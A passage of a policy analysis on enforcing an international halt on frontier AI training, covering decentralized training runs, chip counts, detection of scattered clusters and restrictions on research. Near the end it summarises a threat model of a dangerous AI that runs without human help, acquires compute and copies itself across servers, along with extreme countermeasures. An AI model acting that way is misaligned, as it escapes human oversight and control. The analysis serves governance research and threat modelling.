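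In their simulations of a 5-billion-weight model trained across eight data centres at one second per step, ordinary training needs links of 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 95 per cent of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3, or 0.84 with 4-bit values. Even 0.84 gigabits per second is 14 times the typical home upload speed, and the model is small by current standards. But Decoupled DiLoCo's links are slower than the 25 gigabits per second above which the draft treaty counts connected machines as one cluster, so inspectors would have to rely on the rule about machines that work on the same task.

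The loss of quality was small. A 5-billion-weight model trained on a trillion tokens, using about 3 × 10²² FLOP, averaged 69.8 on text tests with eight learners and 70.1 with ordinary training. At 9 billion weights, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 0.2 points higher than ordinary training on text tests and 0.9 points lower on image tests. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the results do not show how much quality would be lost at 10²⁶ FLOP, although Charles and colleagues' findings suggest that larger models lose less.

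Google has its own reasons to develop the method. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent breakdowns, eight learners spent 88 per cent of their time on useful work, against 58 per cent for a synchronized system designed to keep going when chips fail. The company can also mix old and new chips in one run and borrow idle ones wherever they are. In one test, repeatedly raising the number of learners from 4 to 16 cut training to 62 per cent of the usual time with no loss of quality. The same flexibility would help someone who had to build a secret cluster from whatever chips were available.

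Google has published the method, so a government or firm with several much smaller sites can use it too.

### Networks of independent owners

Open networks face harder conditions than Google does. Their connections are slow, their machines differ, and participants come and go, and some may cheat. Epoch AI considers slow connections the most serious of these problems and expects clever engineering to solve the others.

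INTELLECT-1 was an early success at training across sites. Participants chosen by Prime Intellect together contributed up to 14 nodes with eight H100s each. They trained a 10-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) puts each of the run's pauses for synchronization at 8.3 minutes, so the chips were computing about 82 per cent of the time. Epoch AI puts each pause at 7 minutes.

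Lidin and colleagues trained a larger model, Covenant-72B, in a run that anyone could join. In March 2026 they described it as the largest collaborative run of its kind. Each participant had at least eight B200s, Nvidia's successor to the H100. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, with an average of 17 at any time, and at least 70 took part overall. The run trained 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out at about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

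A validator decides which contributions count by applying each participant's update to the model and checking whether the model then predicts a sample of text better. Participants must train on assigned data, and an update that helps more on other data than on the assigned data gets a negative score, which discourages people from copying each other. The system also scales down unusually large updates so that no one can dominate a round. Participants earn rewards through a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and extra participants are available to replace any who leave.

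Lidin and colleagues report that the nodes computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so the chips were busy 94.5 per cent of the time. They also report link speeds of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, which are hard to reconcile with a 70-second exchange. Each compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, so at those speeds a node would need more than two minutes to upload its own and about ten to download everyone else's. The participants probably had faster links or moved some data while they were computing. Otherwise, the chips would have been busy only a little over 60 per cent of the time.

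The next table compares the internet-trained models with models that companies and research groups trained in single clusters. Each compute figure is 6 times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. MMLU is a broad knowledge test with four answer choices per question, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage.

| Model | Training | Weights | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag |
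|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | One cluster | 7 billion | 8 × 10²² | 41.7% | 76.2% |
| K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% | 84.3% |

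Covenant-72B scores close to the two large models trained on single clusters, although one of them, Llama 2 70B, used almost twice as much compute. The comparison somewhat favors Covenant-72B, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and methods and data have improved a great deal since. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models also differ in data and training recipes, so the table does not isolate the effect of dispersal on performance. A large amount of compute is evidently not enough to make a training run over the internet succeed. Consilience, from the start-up Nous Research, did no better than random guessing on MMLU, even though its first run used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1.

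INTELLECT-1 also seems weak compared with Llama 2 7B, which took only slightly more compute. Epoch AI makes a more favorable comparison with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small Alibaba model released around the same time that used a similar amount of compute and has a similar overall capability score. That comparison suggests the loss of quality was modest.

The networks are also less dispersed than their reputation suggests. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed a machine with eight data-centre chips, far beyond what a typical volunteer owns, and all the participants exchanged updates through storage rented from one company, Cloudflare. The run shows that about twenty well-equipped sites can train a fairly large model together, but it is much weaker evidence that thousands of home computers could.

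### How large internet runs could become

Epoch AI thinks bandwidth will not limit training across sites any time soon. It starts from INTELLECT-1 and adds methods that others have tested separately. Sending 4 bits per value instead of 8, and only a quarter of the values, would let the same bandwidth support a model eight times as large. A model that size should train on about eight times as much text, so the run would take about 64 times the compute.

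Overlapping communication with computation would add more. If the model grows by a factor of *n*, each exchange takes *n* times as long. The computing time between exchanges falls by a factor of about *n*^0.7, because a larger run would use many more chips. Exchanges stay hidden behind the computing as long as

7 × *n* ≤ 38 / *n*^0.7

which allows *n* to reach about 2.7. Epoch AI rounds this down to a model twice as large, with four times the compute. All the changes together would permit a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 15 times the level at which the draft treaty would ban training. The estimate leaves out the bits that tell a receiver which values a node has sent. A simple one-bit marker for every weight would halve the eightfold gain. Nobody has tried all the methods together at that scale, either.

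Covenant-72B supports part of this forecast. The model is about seven times as large as INTELLECT-1 but trained on almost the same amount of text, so it used only eight times the compute. Lidin and colleagues had to extend their training schedule because fewer people took part than planned, which left them short of chips, as Epoch AI expected.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Compute in these internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while compute for the largest models was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

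Epoch AI doubts that the faster trend can last that long and compares the networks with three other pools of computing:

- **Idle AI chips.** The largest data centres held about 300,000 H100-equivalents each, less than 2 per cent of the world's stock. Many of the other chips may stand idle for long periods, but a network could persuade only some of the owners to join.
- **Folding@home.** The volunteer project peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second by Epoch AI's count, about twice the figure that Long uses. At that speed, 100 days of training would come to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to GPT-4. This assumes that volunteers' computers would train a model as efficiently as they simulated proteins, which involves much less exchange of data.
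- **Bitcoin.** The mining network has cost about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI site drawing about a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Like Long's comparison with Bitcoin, this shows only how much people will invest when a network pays them.

From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that networks could become 30 to 3,000 times as fast and, with longer runs, could use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute per run. It estimates that the current growth could continue for three to six years. However, at 20-fold a year, compute would grow 50-fold in 16 months and 5,000-fold in less than three years, so growth would have to slow for the estimate to hold. Epoch AI does not expect internet runs to reach the frontier this decade, and thinks the leading companies are unlikely to train over the internet because they can afford more efficient data centres.

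Growth in the compute used for decentralized training may already have slowed. Covenant-72B appeared about 15 months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times the compute. That is about fivefold growth a year, no faster than at the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence for a trend, but at that pace decentralized networks would not catch up with the frontier.

Training runs spread across sites are much closer to the fixed limits of a halt than to the frontier. INTELLECT-1 used six times the compute at which the draft treaty would require monitoring, and Covenant-72B used almost half the amount that it would ban. If the compute of such runs grows fivefold a year, they would pass the ban's threshold about six months after Covenant-72B. Epoch AI sees a similar problem for any regulation that relies on finding large data centres, since it would miss models trained across dispersed sites.

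Open networks have to recruit participants in public, which a secret project could not do. But a state that already owned the chips would not have to recruit anyone or guard against cheating, and it could give every site the same hardware and a good connection. Google's results with eight learners are therefore a better guide to what such a state could do than the record of the open networks.

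## How many chips and sites a halt would have to cover

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous training run needs. Spreading a run across many sites increases that number, because distributed training uses compute less efficiently, but it lets each site be smaller. This makes the run harder to find for inspectors who look for large buildings and heavy power use. It matters much less to inspectors who count chips, since the developer still has to acquire all of them. Counting chips stops working only when better algorithms have made the total small.

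### A rough example

A run the size of Grok 4's shows how the two trends combine. The published estimate for that model, which xAI released in 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation an H100 delivers about 1.25 × 10²² FLOP a year, so the number of H100s that the run would occupy for a year is

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (1.25 × 10²²) = 40,000

This estimate uses Grok 4 as a stand-in for whatever model a halt would have to prevent. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, so the training run would take about 0.25 per cent of it.

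If the compute needed for the same run falls by a factor of *g* each year, the run would need 40,000 / *g*ᵗ chips after *t* years. Its compute starts at 500 times the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would drop below the limit after log 500 / log *g* years. The table uses values of *g* from the estimates compared earlier.

| Yearly fall in compute needs | Chips needed after three years | Years until the run takes less than 10²⁴ FLOP | Years until 16 chips could finish it in a year |
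|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1,500 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| 6-fold | 185 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 16-fold | 10 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 60-fold | Less than 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

At the slowest rate, inspectors would be looking for about 1,500 chips after three years. Scher and colleagues think governments could probably find a cluster of 10,000 chips but are unsure whether they could find one of 1,000. At the 16-fold rate, the whole run would fit in one cluster too small to require registration.

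Now suppose the developer divides the run among groups of 16 chips. If scattering cost nothing, it would take 2,500 groups. But on Epoch AI's rough estimate, every eightfold increase in the number of nodes multiplies the compute needed by 1.5. More groups raise the penalty, and a higher penalty calls for more groups, so the number of sites *M* has to satisfy

*M* = 2,500 × 1.5^(log *M* / log 8)

This gives about 16,600 sites with about 266,000 chips in total. That is 1.7 per cent of the stock and more than six times as many chips as one large site would need. If compute needs fell threefold a year for three years, about 280 sites with a total of 4,400 chips would be enough. If they fell sixfold a year instead, about 21 sites would be enough. The number of sites falls faster than compute needs because the penalty is also smaller for a run with fewer sites.

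The smaller factor, about 1.25, would give 6,400 sites at first and 160 after three years. Both factors come from experiments with at most eight nodes.

The difference in power use is just as large. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's Colossus site used about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, as much as 250,000 households. At that ratio, a single site with 40,000 chips would draw 60 megawatts, while a group of 16 chips would draw about as much as 20 households. Electricity records and satellite images could help to find the large site but would be of little use for finding the small groups.

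The example leaves out several difficulties. It assumes that each group of 16 chips, with 1,280 gigabytes of memory, can hold the model during training. The weights of the top open models alone take up about 1,000 gigabytes, and training a model takes more memory than running it. A developer without good training data, or without a capable model to learn from, would not get the full gain in efficiency. The 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP covers only the final run, and the experiments leading up to it would take more chips.

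Nobody knows whether the rates will last, either, or whether they hold for a developer with few chips.

Faster hardware reduces the number of chips a developer needs. Pilz and colleagues cite an improvement of about 1.38-fold a year in the 16-bit speed of AI chips. If that continued, fewer than 600 actual chips might supply the 1,500 H100-equivalents needed after three years.

### Where the chips are now

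Pilz and colleagues collected public data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. The United States had about 75 per cent of their combined performance and China 15 per cent. Companies' share rose from 40 to 80 per cent over the period, while the share held by governments and universities fell. The sites also grew. In January 2019 no leading system had more than 27,648 chips, but six years later Colossus had 200,000.

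That concentration would help a halt, but the dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity and deliberately leaves out small systems. It includes only systems with at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading one, which by March 2025 meant roughly 2,000 H100s. A run that needed 1,500 chips could take place entirely on machines too small for the dataset.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a fuller count, based on sales figures. It found that Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. All Chinese companies combined held just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, and their share had been shrinking. This is much less than the 15 per cent in the supercomputer data, but Pilz and colleagues sorted a sample of machines by location, while Epoch AI sorted chips by owner, wherever the owner keeps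 them.

A halt could start with the five American companies that own about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, since they know where their chips are and could give governments a list. The other 30 per cent would come to more than 4 million H100-equivalents, over a hundred times what the example run needs in one place. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes a significant minority of the total stock to buyers other than the big cloud companies, the leading AI developers and Chinese customers. Epoch AI's map of large data centres still covers less than half of the world's AI compute.

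Inspectors could not limit themselves to the famous AI companies, because those companies probably do not use most of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. OpenAI, the best documented of the five, had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, nearly all rented. Much of the compute outside these five companies probably goes to smaller language-model developers, to people running open models, and to systems that recommend posts, generate images or control robots.

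Compute may become more concentrated, which would help inspectors. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the industry. If the two had 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadrupled their own each year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent in five.

Chips are also hard to track between the factory and the data centre. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. Manufacturers often record a sale when a chip reaches the firm that builds it into a server, which may not be the firm that will use it. A register would have to track chips through those intermediate owners too.

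None of these counts includes smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites a quite uncertain estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024. That is too few to challenge the American companies' lead. Even allowing for the A100's lower speed, it is close to the number the example run needs at a single site, though well short of the 266,000 the run would need if the chips were split into groups of 16. If the compute needed fell threefold each year for three years, one year's smuggling at the 2024 rate would supply many times more chips than either version of the run required.

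### What scattering does to detection and shutdown

Kryś and colleagues say governments could lose the ability to detect training runs and shut them down. They think post-training is especially well suited to slow connections, so a group with scattered chips may find it easier to strengthen an existing model than to train a new one. Venture capitalists had put about $145 million into the main decentralized-training start-ups by mid-2025, so the methods are likely to keep improving.

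*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) suggests that developers could train above the thresholds proposed in chip-based rules by using clusters too small to require registration, though at a higher cost.

The outlook for enforcement is better where the developer rents its chips. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose a way to catch runs that someone has split up to stay below a reporting limit, using what cloud companies can realistically observe about their customers. They conclude that it would probably work in practice against a range of adversaries. Kryś and colleagues had warned a year earlier that customer identity checks and workload monitoring were not improving fast enough, but this is compatible with the later finding because they were describing what providers were doing rather than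 what they could do. Monitoring by cloud providers would still miss a state or company that trains on its own chips.

A training run is easier to shut down if someone is in charge of it. A government can order one company to stop a run, even if the run covers several of its data centres. Kryś and colleagues describe a harder case, a peer-to-peer network whose machines coordinate directly. New participants could join without anyone's approval, and the others would check their work using cryptographic proofs. If one machine failed or the police seized it, the rest would reorganise and continue. Nobody had built such a network for training by mid-2025, though several groups were trying.

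The same design could be used to run finished models. Kryś and colleagues point out that publishing a model's weights does not immediately let everyone use it at large scale, because serving many people takes specialised chips that usually sit in big clusters and cost more than most people can afford. Governments could intervene at those clusters, but they would lose that point of control too if people could run the model across a peer-to-peer network. The risk would be greater with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

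A register of chips would still cover many of today's networks. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight B200s, or about 18 H100-equivalents by Nvidia's published speeds. That is over the draft treaty's limit of 16, so every participant would have had to move those chips into a monitored facility. The fastest memory also often makes up nearly half the price of the most advanced chips, which puts them out of reach for most participants in such networks. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could also cover memory speed and the equipment that links chips inside a machine.

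### How governments could respond

Lowering the cluster threshold, the simplest response to scattered training, would do less than it seems. In the example, halving the limit to 8 chips would raise the number of sites from about 16,600 to 39,000, but the developer would need only about a fifth more chips. By the same formula, even a one-chip limit would only double the number of chips needed, although a single chip could not hold a model of that size and the evidence for the formula does not extend nearly that far.

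A lower limit would also cover many more law-abiding owners. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025, which a university department or a small firm could afford. Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find. A lower limit would help mainly by forcing a secret run to use more sites, which gives inspectors more chances to find one.

Each site normally has to hold the whole model, so a cap on the memory of unmonitored clusters, which Barnett lists as a possible response, would most constrain very large models. It would do less as smaller models became more capable. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier, though developers may have tuned the small models to the tests. This means that a fixed memory limit permits better models each year, though not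 that anyone could train one at home, since training takes far more computing power than running a model. Developers can also divide one model among several sites, as Pluralis has done with small models.

Chip registers can cover sites of any size. Whether they can enforce a halt depends on how many chips remain unmonitored, either because the rules leave them out or because nobody has found them. In the example, a halt would be certain to prevent the run only if fewer than 40,000 chips remained unmonitored, so governments would have to account for 99.75 per cent of the late-2025 stock. After three years, they would have to account for 99.99 per cent of the same stock at the threefold rate, and at the sixfold rate they could miss only about one chip in 85,000.

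These figures assume that all the missing chips would end up with one developer. If they belonged to thousands of unconnected owners, a halt could still work with many more missing. It would be harder to enforce against a state that set out to collect chips.

Outside estimates of the number of chips are not precise enough to enforce a halt. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges in which the high end is mostly about twice the low end. Manufacturers' and customers' own records would be much better, and Barnett considers new chips considerably easier to track than existing ones, because a few factories make nearly all of them. A register limited to new chips would cover most of the stock within a few years, since the stock roughly tripled in 2025. But chips generally last several years, and the millions already sold would stay off the register unless governments found those too. Smuggled chips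 may leave no formal records.

People may be able to reveal what records miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use technology: security features in chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues think people could get around the technical methods until substantially more research is done, but governments could start on the other three with relatively little preparation.

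A data tap or power sensor works only at a site that inspectors know about. Whistleblowers, interviews and spies could help find hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips, but it is unclear how well they would work. A whistleblower programme depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are, and an interview depends on whether the person questioned can lie convincingly. Intelligence agencies can act without another state's consent, but they may be unable to prove their findings to third parties.

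Scattering makes this kind of exposure more likely. Suppose each site had a 1 per cent chance of coming to light during the year. The chance that at least one of *M* sites did so would be

1 − 0.99ᴹ

If each site had a 1 per cent chance of being discovered, the chance of finding at least one would be 94 per cent for 280 sites, 19 per cent for 21 sites and 1 per cent for a single site. The 1 per cent is invented, and the sites' chances would not be independent, because a state good at keeping one site secret is probably good at hiding the others. Finding one site of 280 would barely slow the run unless it led inspectors to the rest. Still, a scattered run has more sites that could be discovered than a compact one, and better algorithms would remove that weakness by cutting the number of sites.

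Short-notice inspections, known in arms control as challenge inspections, would let a government check a suspicious site before anyone could remove the chips. Scher and colleagues list them among their methods for locating chips, along with power monitoring and supply-chain records. Inspectors would need leads from the other methods to choose which buildings to check. In a search for 16 chips, a vague lead would fit an enormous number of buildings.

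Military sites are the hardest places to inspect. Barnett expects some governments to keep AI chips in secret facilities and refuse to let rivals see them, and even an honest state would have to convince its rivals that it had hidden nothing there. Satellite images, purchase records and studies of the power supply might partly replace a visit, but they would work better for a large data centre than for a few racks of chips on an army base. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, a presumption nuclear inspectors have been able to make. This would give inspectors a remedy when a state refuses entry, but it would also turn ordinary military secrecy into a treaty dispute.

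All these measures become more intrusive as the target shrinks. Baker and colleagues confined their proposals to the use of thousands of chips for several months, partly to leave smaller activities alone and to limit the power that verification gives the state. The example run would fall outside that scope within three years at any of the rates in the table. Governments could extend the checks to smaller clusters, but they would give up one of the main protections against abuse, and the checks would increasingly affect researchers and small firms with no connection to dangerous AI.

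### When the dangerous model already exists

The count so far covers only the chips needed to train a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, a halt would also have to cover every cluster that could run it. The weights of a model the size of today's top open ones would fit on 16 H100s.

If 1 per cent of the late-2025 stock stayed in small, permitted clusters, that would be about 157,000 chips, or some 9,800 groups of 16. Even if one developer controlled all of these chips, they would be too few for the example run at present efficiency, so a halt on training could leave them alone. But if somebody then released a dangerous model, each group could run it on its own, so governments would have to watch all 9,800.

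A small cluster can serve many people with a finished model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI serves around one billion users and does its research with the 1.7 million H100-equivalents it had at the end of 2025. That is about 600 users per chip, so 16 chips could serve nearly 10,000 people at OpenAI's average level of use. Kryś and colleagues are right that running a model for millions of people still takes large clusters. That would limit a company selling access to a dangerous model, or a group using one for huge amounts of research, but not someone who needed help with one weapon.

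Barnett proposes two checks for such clusters, and both have drawbacks. One is to look for forbidden work, such as research on biological weapons or on improving AI, by examining what people ask the model to do. This would expose private and commercial information unless the checks could protect it. The other is to check that the chips run only approved models. This reveals less, but the chips would need a reliable way to prove what they are running. Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems in building one, and the older chips already in use might need replacing.

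Barnett thinks that if a developer had shared the weights with only a few partners, the authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but it would be extremely hard to confirm that nobody had made another copy. After a public release, thousands of people could have the file.

The worst case Barnett considers is a dangerous model that can run without human help, obtain computing power and copy itself to new servers. Inspectors would then have to find a program moving between machines, possibly in countries outside the agreement. He cites a RAND report on extreme measures against such a system, including shutting down the global internet or setting off high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. Even those might fail, because some data centres are shielded against the pulses.

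## Whether a halt would slow the erosion

The estimates of how many chips a halt would have to cover assume that training methods would keep improving at the same pace after the halt began. Progress might slow, because researchers test new methods on the kind of chips that governments would restrict. A cap on compute would slow important discoveries if they need large experiments, but if small experiments are enough, the compute needed to train a dangerous model would keep falling.

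The pace of progress makes a large difference. In the earlier example, compute needs fell threefold each year, which let 16 chips finish the run after about seven years. If the halt cut the pace in half, that would take about 14 years.

### What past discoveries cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements to pre-training that went into two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or into their predecessors. For each improvement he went back to the original research paper, added up the FLOP used in its experiments, and noted the speed of the hardware. Here are four of them:

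| Improvement | What it does | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Hardware (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Basic design of current language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central calculation | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| ZeRO | Divides a model's memory needs among many chips | Negligible | 50 |

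Nine of the 36 methods took almost no FLOP to develop. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so their inventors didn't have to train a whole model to check the result. But testing a method at full scale sometimes required many chips at once, as with ZeRO.

Barnett then counted how many of the improvements researchers could have developed under a strict compute cap. They could have developed about half with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, and about half with no more than eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls probably won't slow it much in rival countries.

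The draft treaty would be looser than these caps. Its cluster threshold is twice as high, and all the experiments behind the Transformer together used 1/250 of the compute at which a single training run would need approval.

However, improvements are becoming more expensive to discover. Excluding those that took almost no compute, the compute behind each one grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. The price of the same chip performance fell only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends continued to 2028, the median improvement would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A cap below that level might slow progress, although the trend could also mean that researchers use more chips when they have them.

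The study has gaps that could push the result either way. Published papers rarely mention failed experiments, and researchers often need much larger runs later to confirm that a method still works at scale. Both omissions make discoveries appear to have needed less compute than they did. But researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. Barnett thinks strong caps could also steer them toward methods that help small training runs, which a secret developer would want.

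The count also treats every improvement as equally valuable. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gain in their experiments to the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, whose advantages grow with compute. The Transformer's inventors needed only one machine with eight chips from 2016, so a cap would not have stopped them. But only far larger runs showed how useful the design was.

### Freezing compute in a forecasting model

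The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a set of equations for forecasting when AI systems will take over AI research, offers another way to estimate the effect. One of its milestones is the automated coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. In the model, progress depends on the compute available for training and experiments, the amount of coding labour, and "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

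One of the model's developers used an unreleased version to see what would happen if compute for training and experiments stopped growing at the start of 2027. With the settings preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the project, the automated coder arrived in 2039 instead of 2030. The developer then explained the result with a simplified calculation:

1. Ten times as much compute for experiments raises research effort about 2.5-fold. That compute is growing about threefold a year, and the project expects this to slow to about twofold by 2030. It therefore adds 30 to 55 per cent to research effort each year.
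2. A hundred times as much coding labour raises research effort only about threefold. Labour is growing 1.5- to 2-fold a year, which adds 10 to 20 per cent.
3. Growth in compute therefore accounts for about 70 per cent of the growth in research effort.
4. Without it, improvements in software would gradually slow to 30 per cent of their normal speed. Over the first 12 years they would average about half.
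5. Training runs would also stop growing, which halves overall progress again. Three years of progress would take about 12.

The delay depends heavily on when compute stops growing. If it stopped at the start of 2029, the automated coder would arrive in March 2031, only about a year late, because by 2029 companies would already have most of the compute and methods they needed.

The fourth step matters most to a halt, because the erosion comes from better software. If the compute needed for a given model would normally fall threefold a year, it would fall 59,000-fold in ten years. At half speed, it would fall about 240-fold. The slowdown would give a halt many more years, but a training run that once took 40,000 chips would still need fewer than 200 after ten years.

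A freeze is also milder than the draft treaty, because companies could keep using all their chips for research. The slowdown under the treaty could therefore be larger.

The numbers are rough. The AI Futures Project warns that only some of the model's settings are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses. The model also leaves out the possibility that researchers would switch to work that needs fewer experiments. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that the model's conclusions held up fairly well in a simpler version. METR, which evaluates AI systems, still considers its estimates of algorithmic progress highly uncertain. The simpler version assumes that compute keeps growing, so it does not test the freeze.

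### What the draft treaty would forbid

Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they worry about three things a cap on compute would not prevent. Steady progress could eventually make dangerous training possible on consumer computers, which they think it would be wrong to monitor. Progress can also come in jumps. The Transformer alone cut compute needs about 7-fold, roughly two years' worth of progress, and another such jump might come with little warning. Finally, somebody might find an approach to AI that needs far fewer chips than current methods.

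The draft treaty divides restricted research into "controlled" work, which could continue under government monitoring, and "prohibited" work, which would be banned. A division of the treaty's technical body would set the boundary and could move it. The rules would also forbid anyone to fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research, to stop companies from evading the ban by splitting a project between countries. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal.

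Scher and colleagues point to existing laws that restrict knowledge. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about designing nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private company. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive*, which planned to publish the principle of the hydrogen bomb. Since 1951, US agencies have also been able to forbid inventors to disclose or even use their own inventions, and they have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography.

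### Watching researchers instead of chips

Inspectors can't see an idea from a satellite, so the treaty would rely mainly on people. Scher and colleagues estimate how many there would be to watch:

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People critical to developing the leading models | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
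| Employees of the main chip and hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics and track where they were employed. They could also place auditors in risky organisations, such as former AI companies. Whistleblowers could get asylum. If inspectors supervising permitted training runs found an unfamiliar method in the code, that would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

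Governments could also offer researchers other work. In 1994, the International Science and Technology Center began helping former Soviet nuclear scientists find peaceful jobs so they would not sell their skills to other countries.

The first two groups in the table are small enough for governments to track. But Barnett found that many useful discoveries took only a few chips, so someone in the larger groups could make the next such discovery. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence agency to notice a large secret project, but concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could be working on another approach to AI unnoticed.

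Barnett thinks classified state research could be as hard to inspect as military data centres. Researchers might move to countries that refused to cooperate. But the best-known researchers would be hard to recruit in secret because their colleagues would notice they had gone.

Open publication makes the erosion harder to slow because a secret programme can start from everything researchers have already published. A ban on new papers would still help, since a secret developer that could not read about other people's discoveries would have to make many more of its own. Of the 17 improvements Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed only five, and he thinks that share is probably inflated because companies tend to cite their own work.

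### Whether such limits are workable or acceptable

Critics doubt that a government can ban research without controlling far more than it intends to. Under nuclear law, for example, the authorities would soon step in if someone openly built a laser system to enrich uranium for weapons, but physicists can freely develop and publish the lasers that might one day make such a system cheap. AI research may have the same problem, since general work in mathematics or computer science could lead to a much more efficient way to train models. Many more people are also interested in AI than in bomb design, so a government might have to police a great deal of private work and speech.

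Supporters of a halt reply that a society can choose not to pursue a line of research. If it seemed that people would soon be able to train dangerous models at home, governments could stop the research leading there rather than wait and then have to monitor every computer. They would not need to catch every enthusiast. It might be enough to end industrial investment and refer any paper announcing a twofold cut in training compute to the authorities. Manufacturers could also make expensive AI chips run only approved code, as phones and game consoles already do. This would not restrict most people's computers, but unlike console buyers, owners of AI chips would not have chosen the restriction.

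The disagreement depends largely on whether independent researchers could make major advances without industrial funding. Barnett's figures suggest that a lack of compute would often not stop them. However, an advance that takes little compute can still be hard to discover. The Transformer took little compute, but its inventors were professional researchers at Google. Public disapproval could also keep talented people away from the work, an effect that compute figures do not measure.

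Scher and colleagues accept that tracking researchers and centralising chips would create tools that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think the alternative is worse, because a private company that built a superintelligence it could control might give unrivalled power to perhaps one to ten people. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near has less reason to accept the risk of government abuse.

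### When AI systems do the research

Interviews and employment records can expose research only if people are doing it. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to become far less effective once AI systems can automate AI research. A state could then make progress without recruiting a large staff that might talk. Since the draft treaty leaves existing models in use, models able to do the research might already be running when the halt began. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence.

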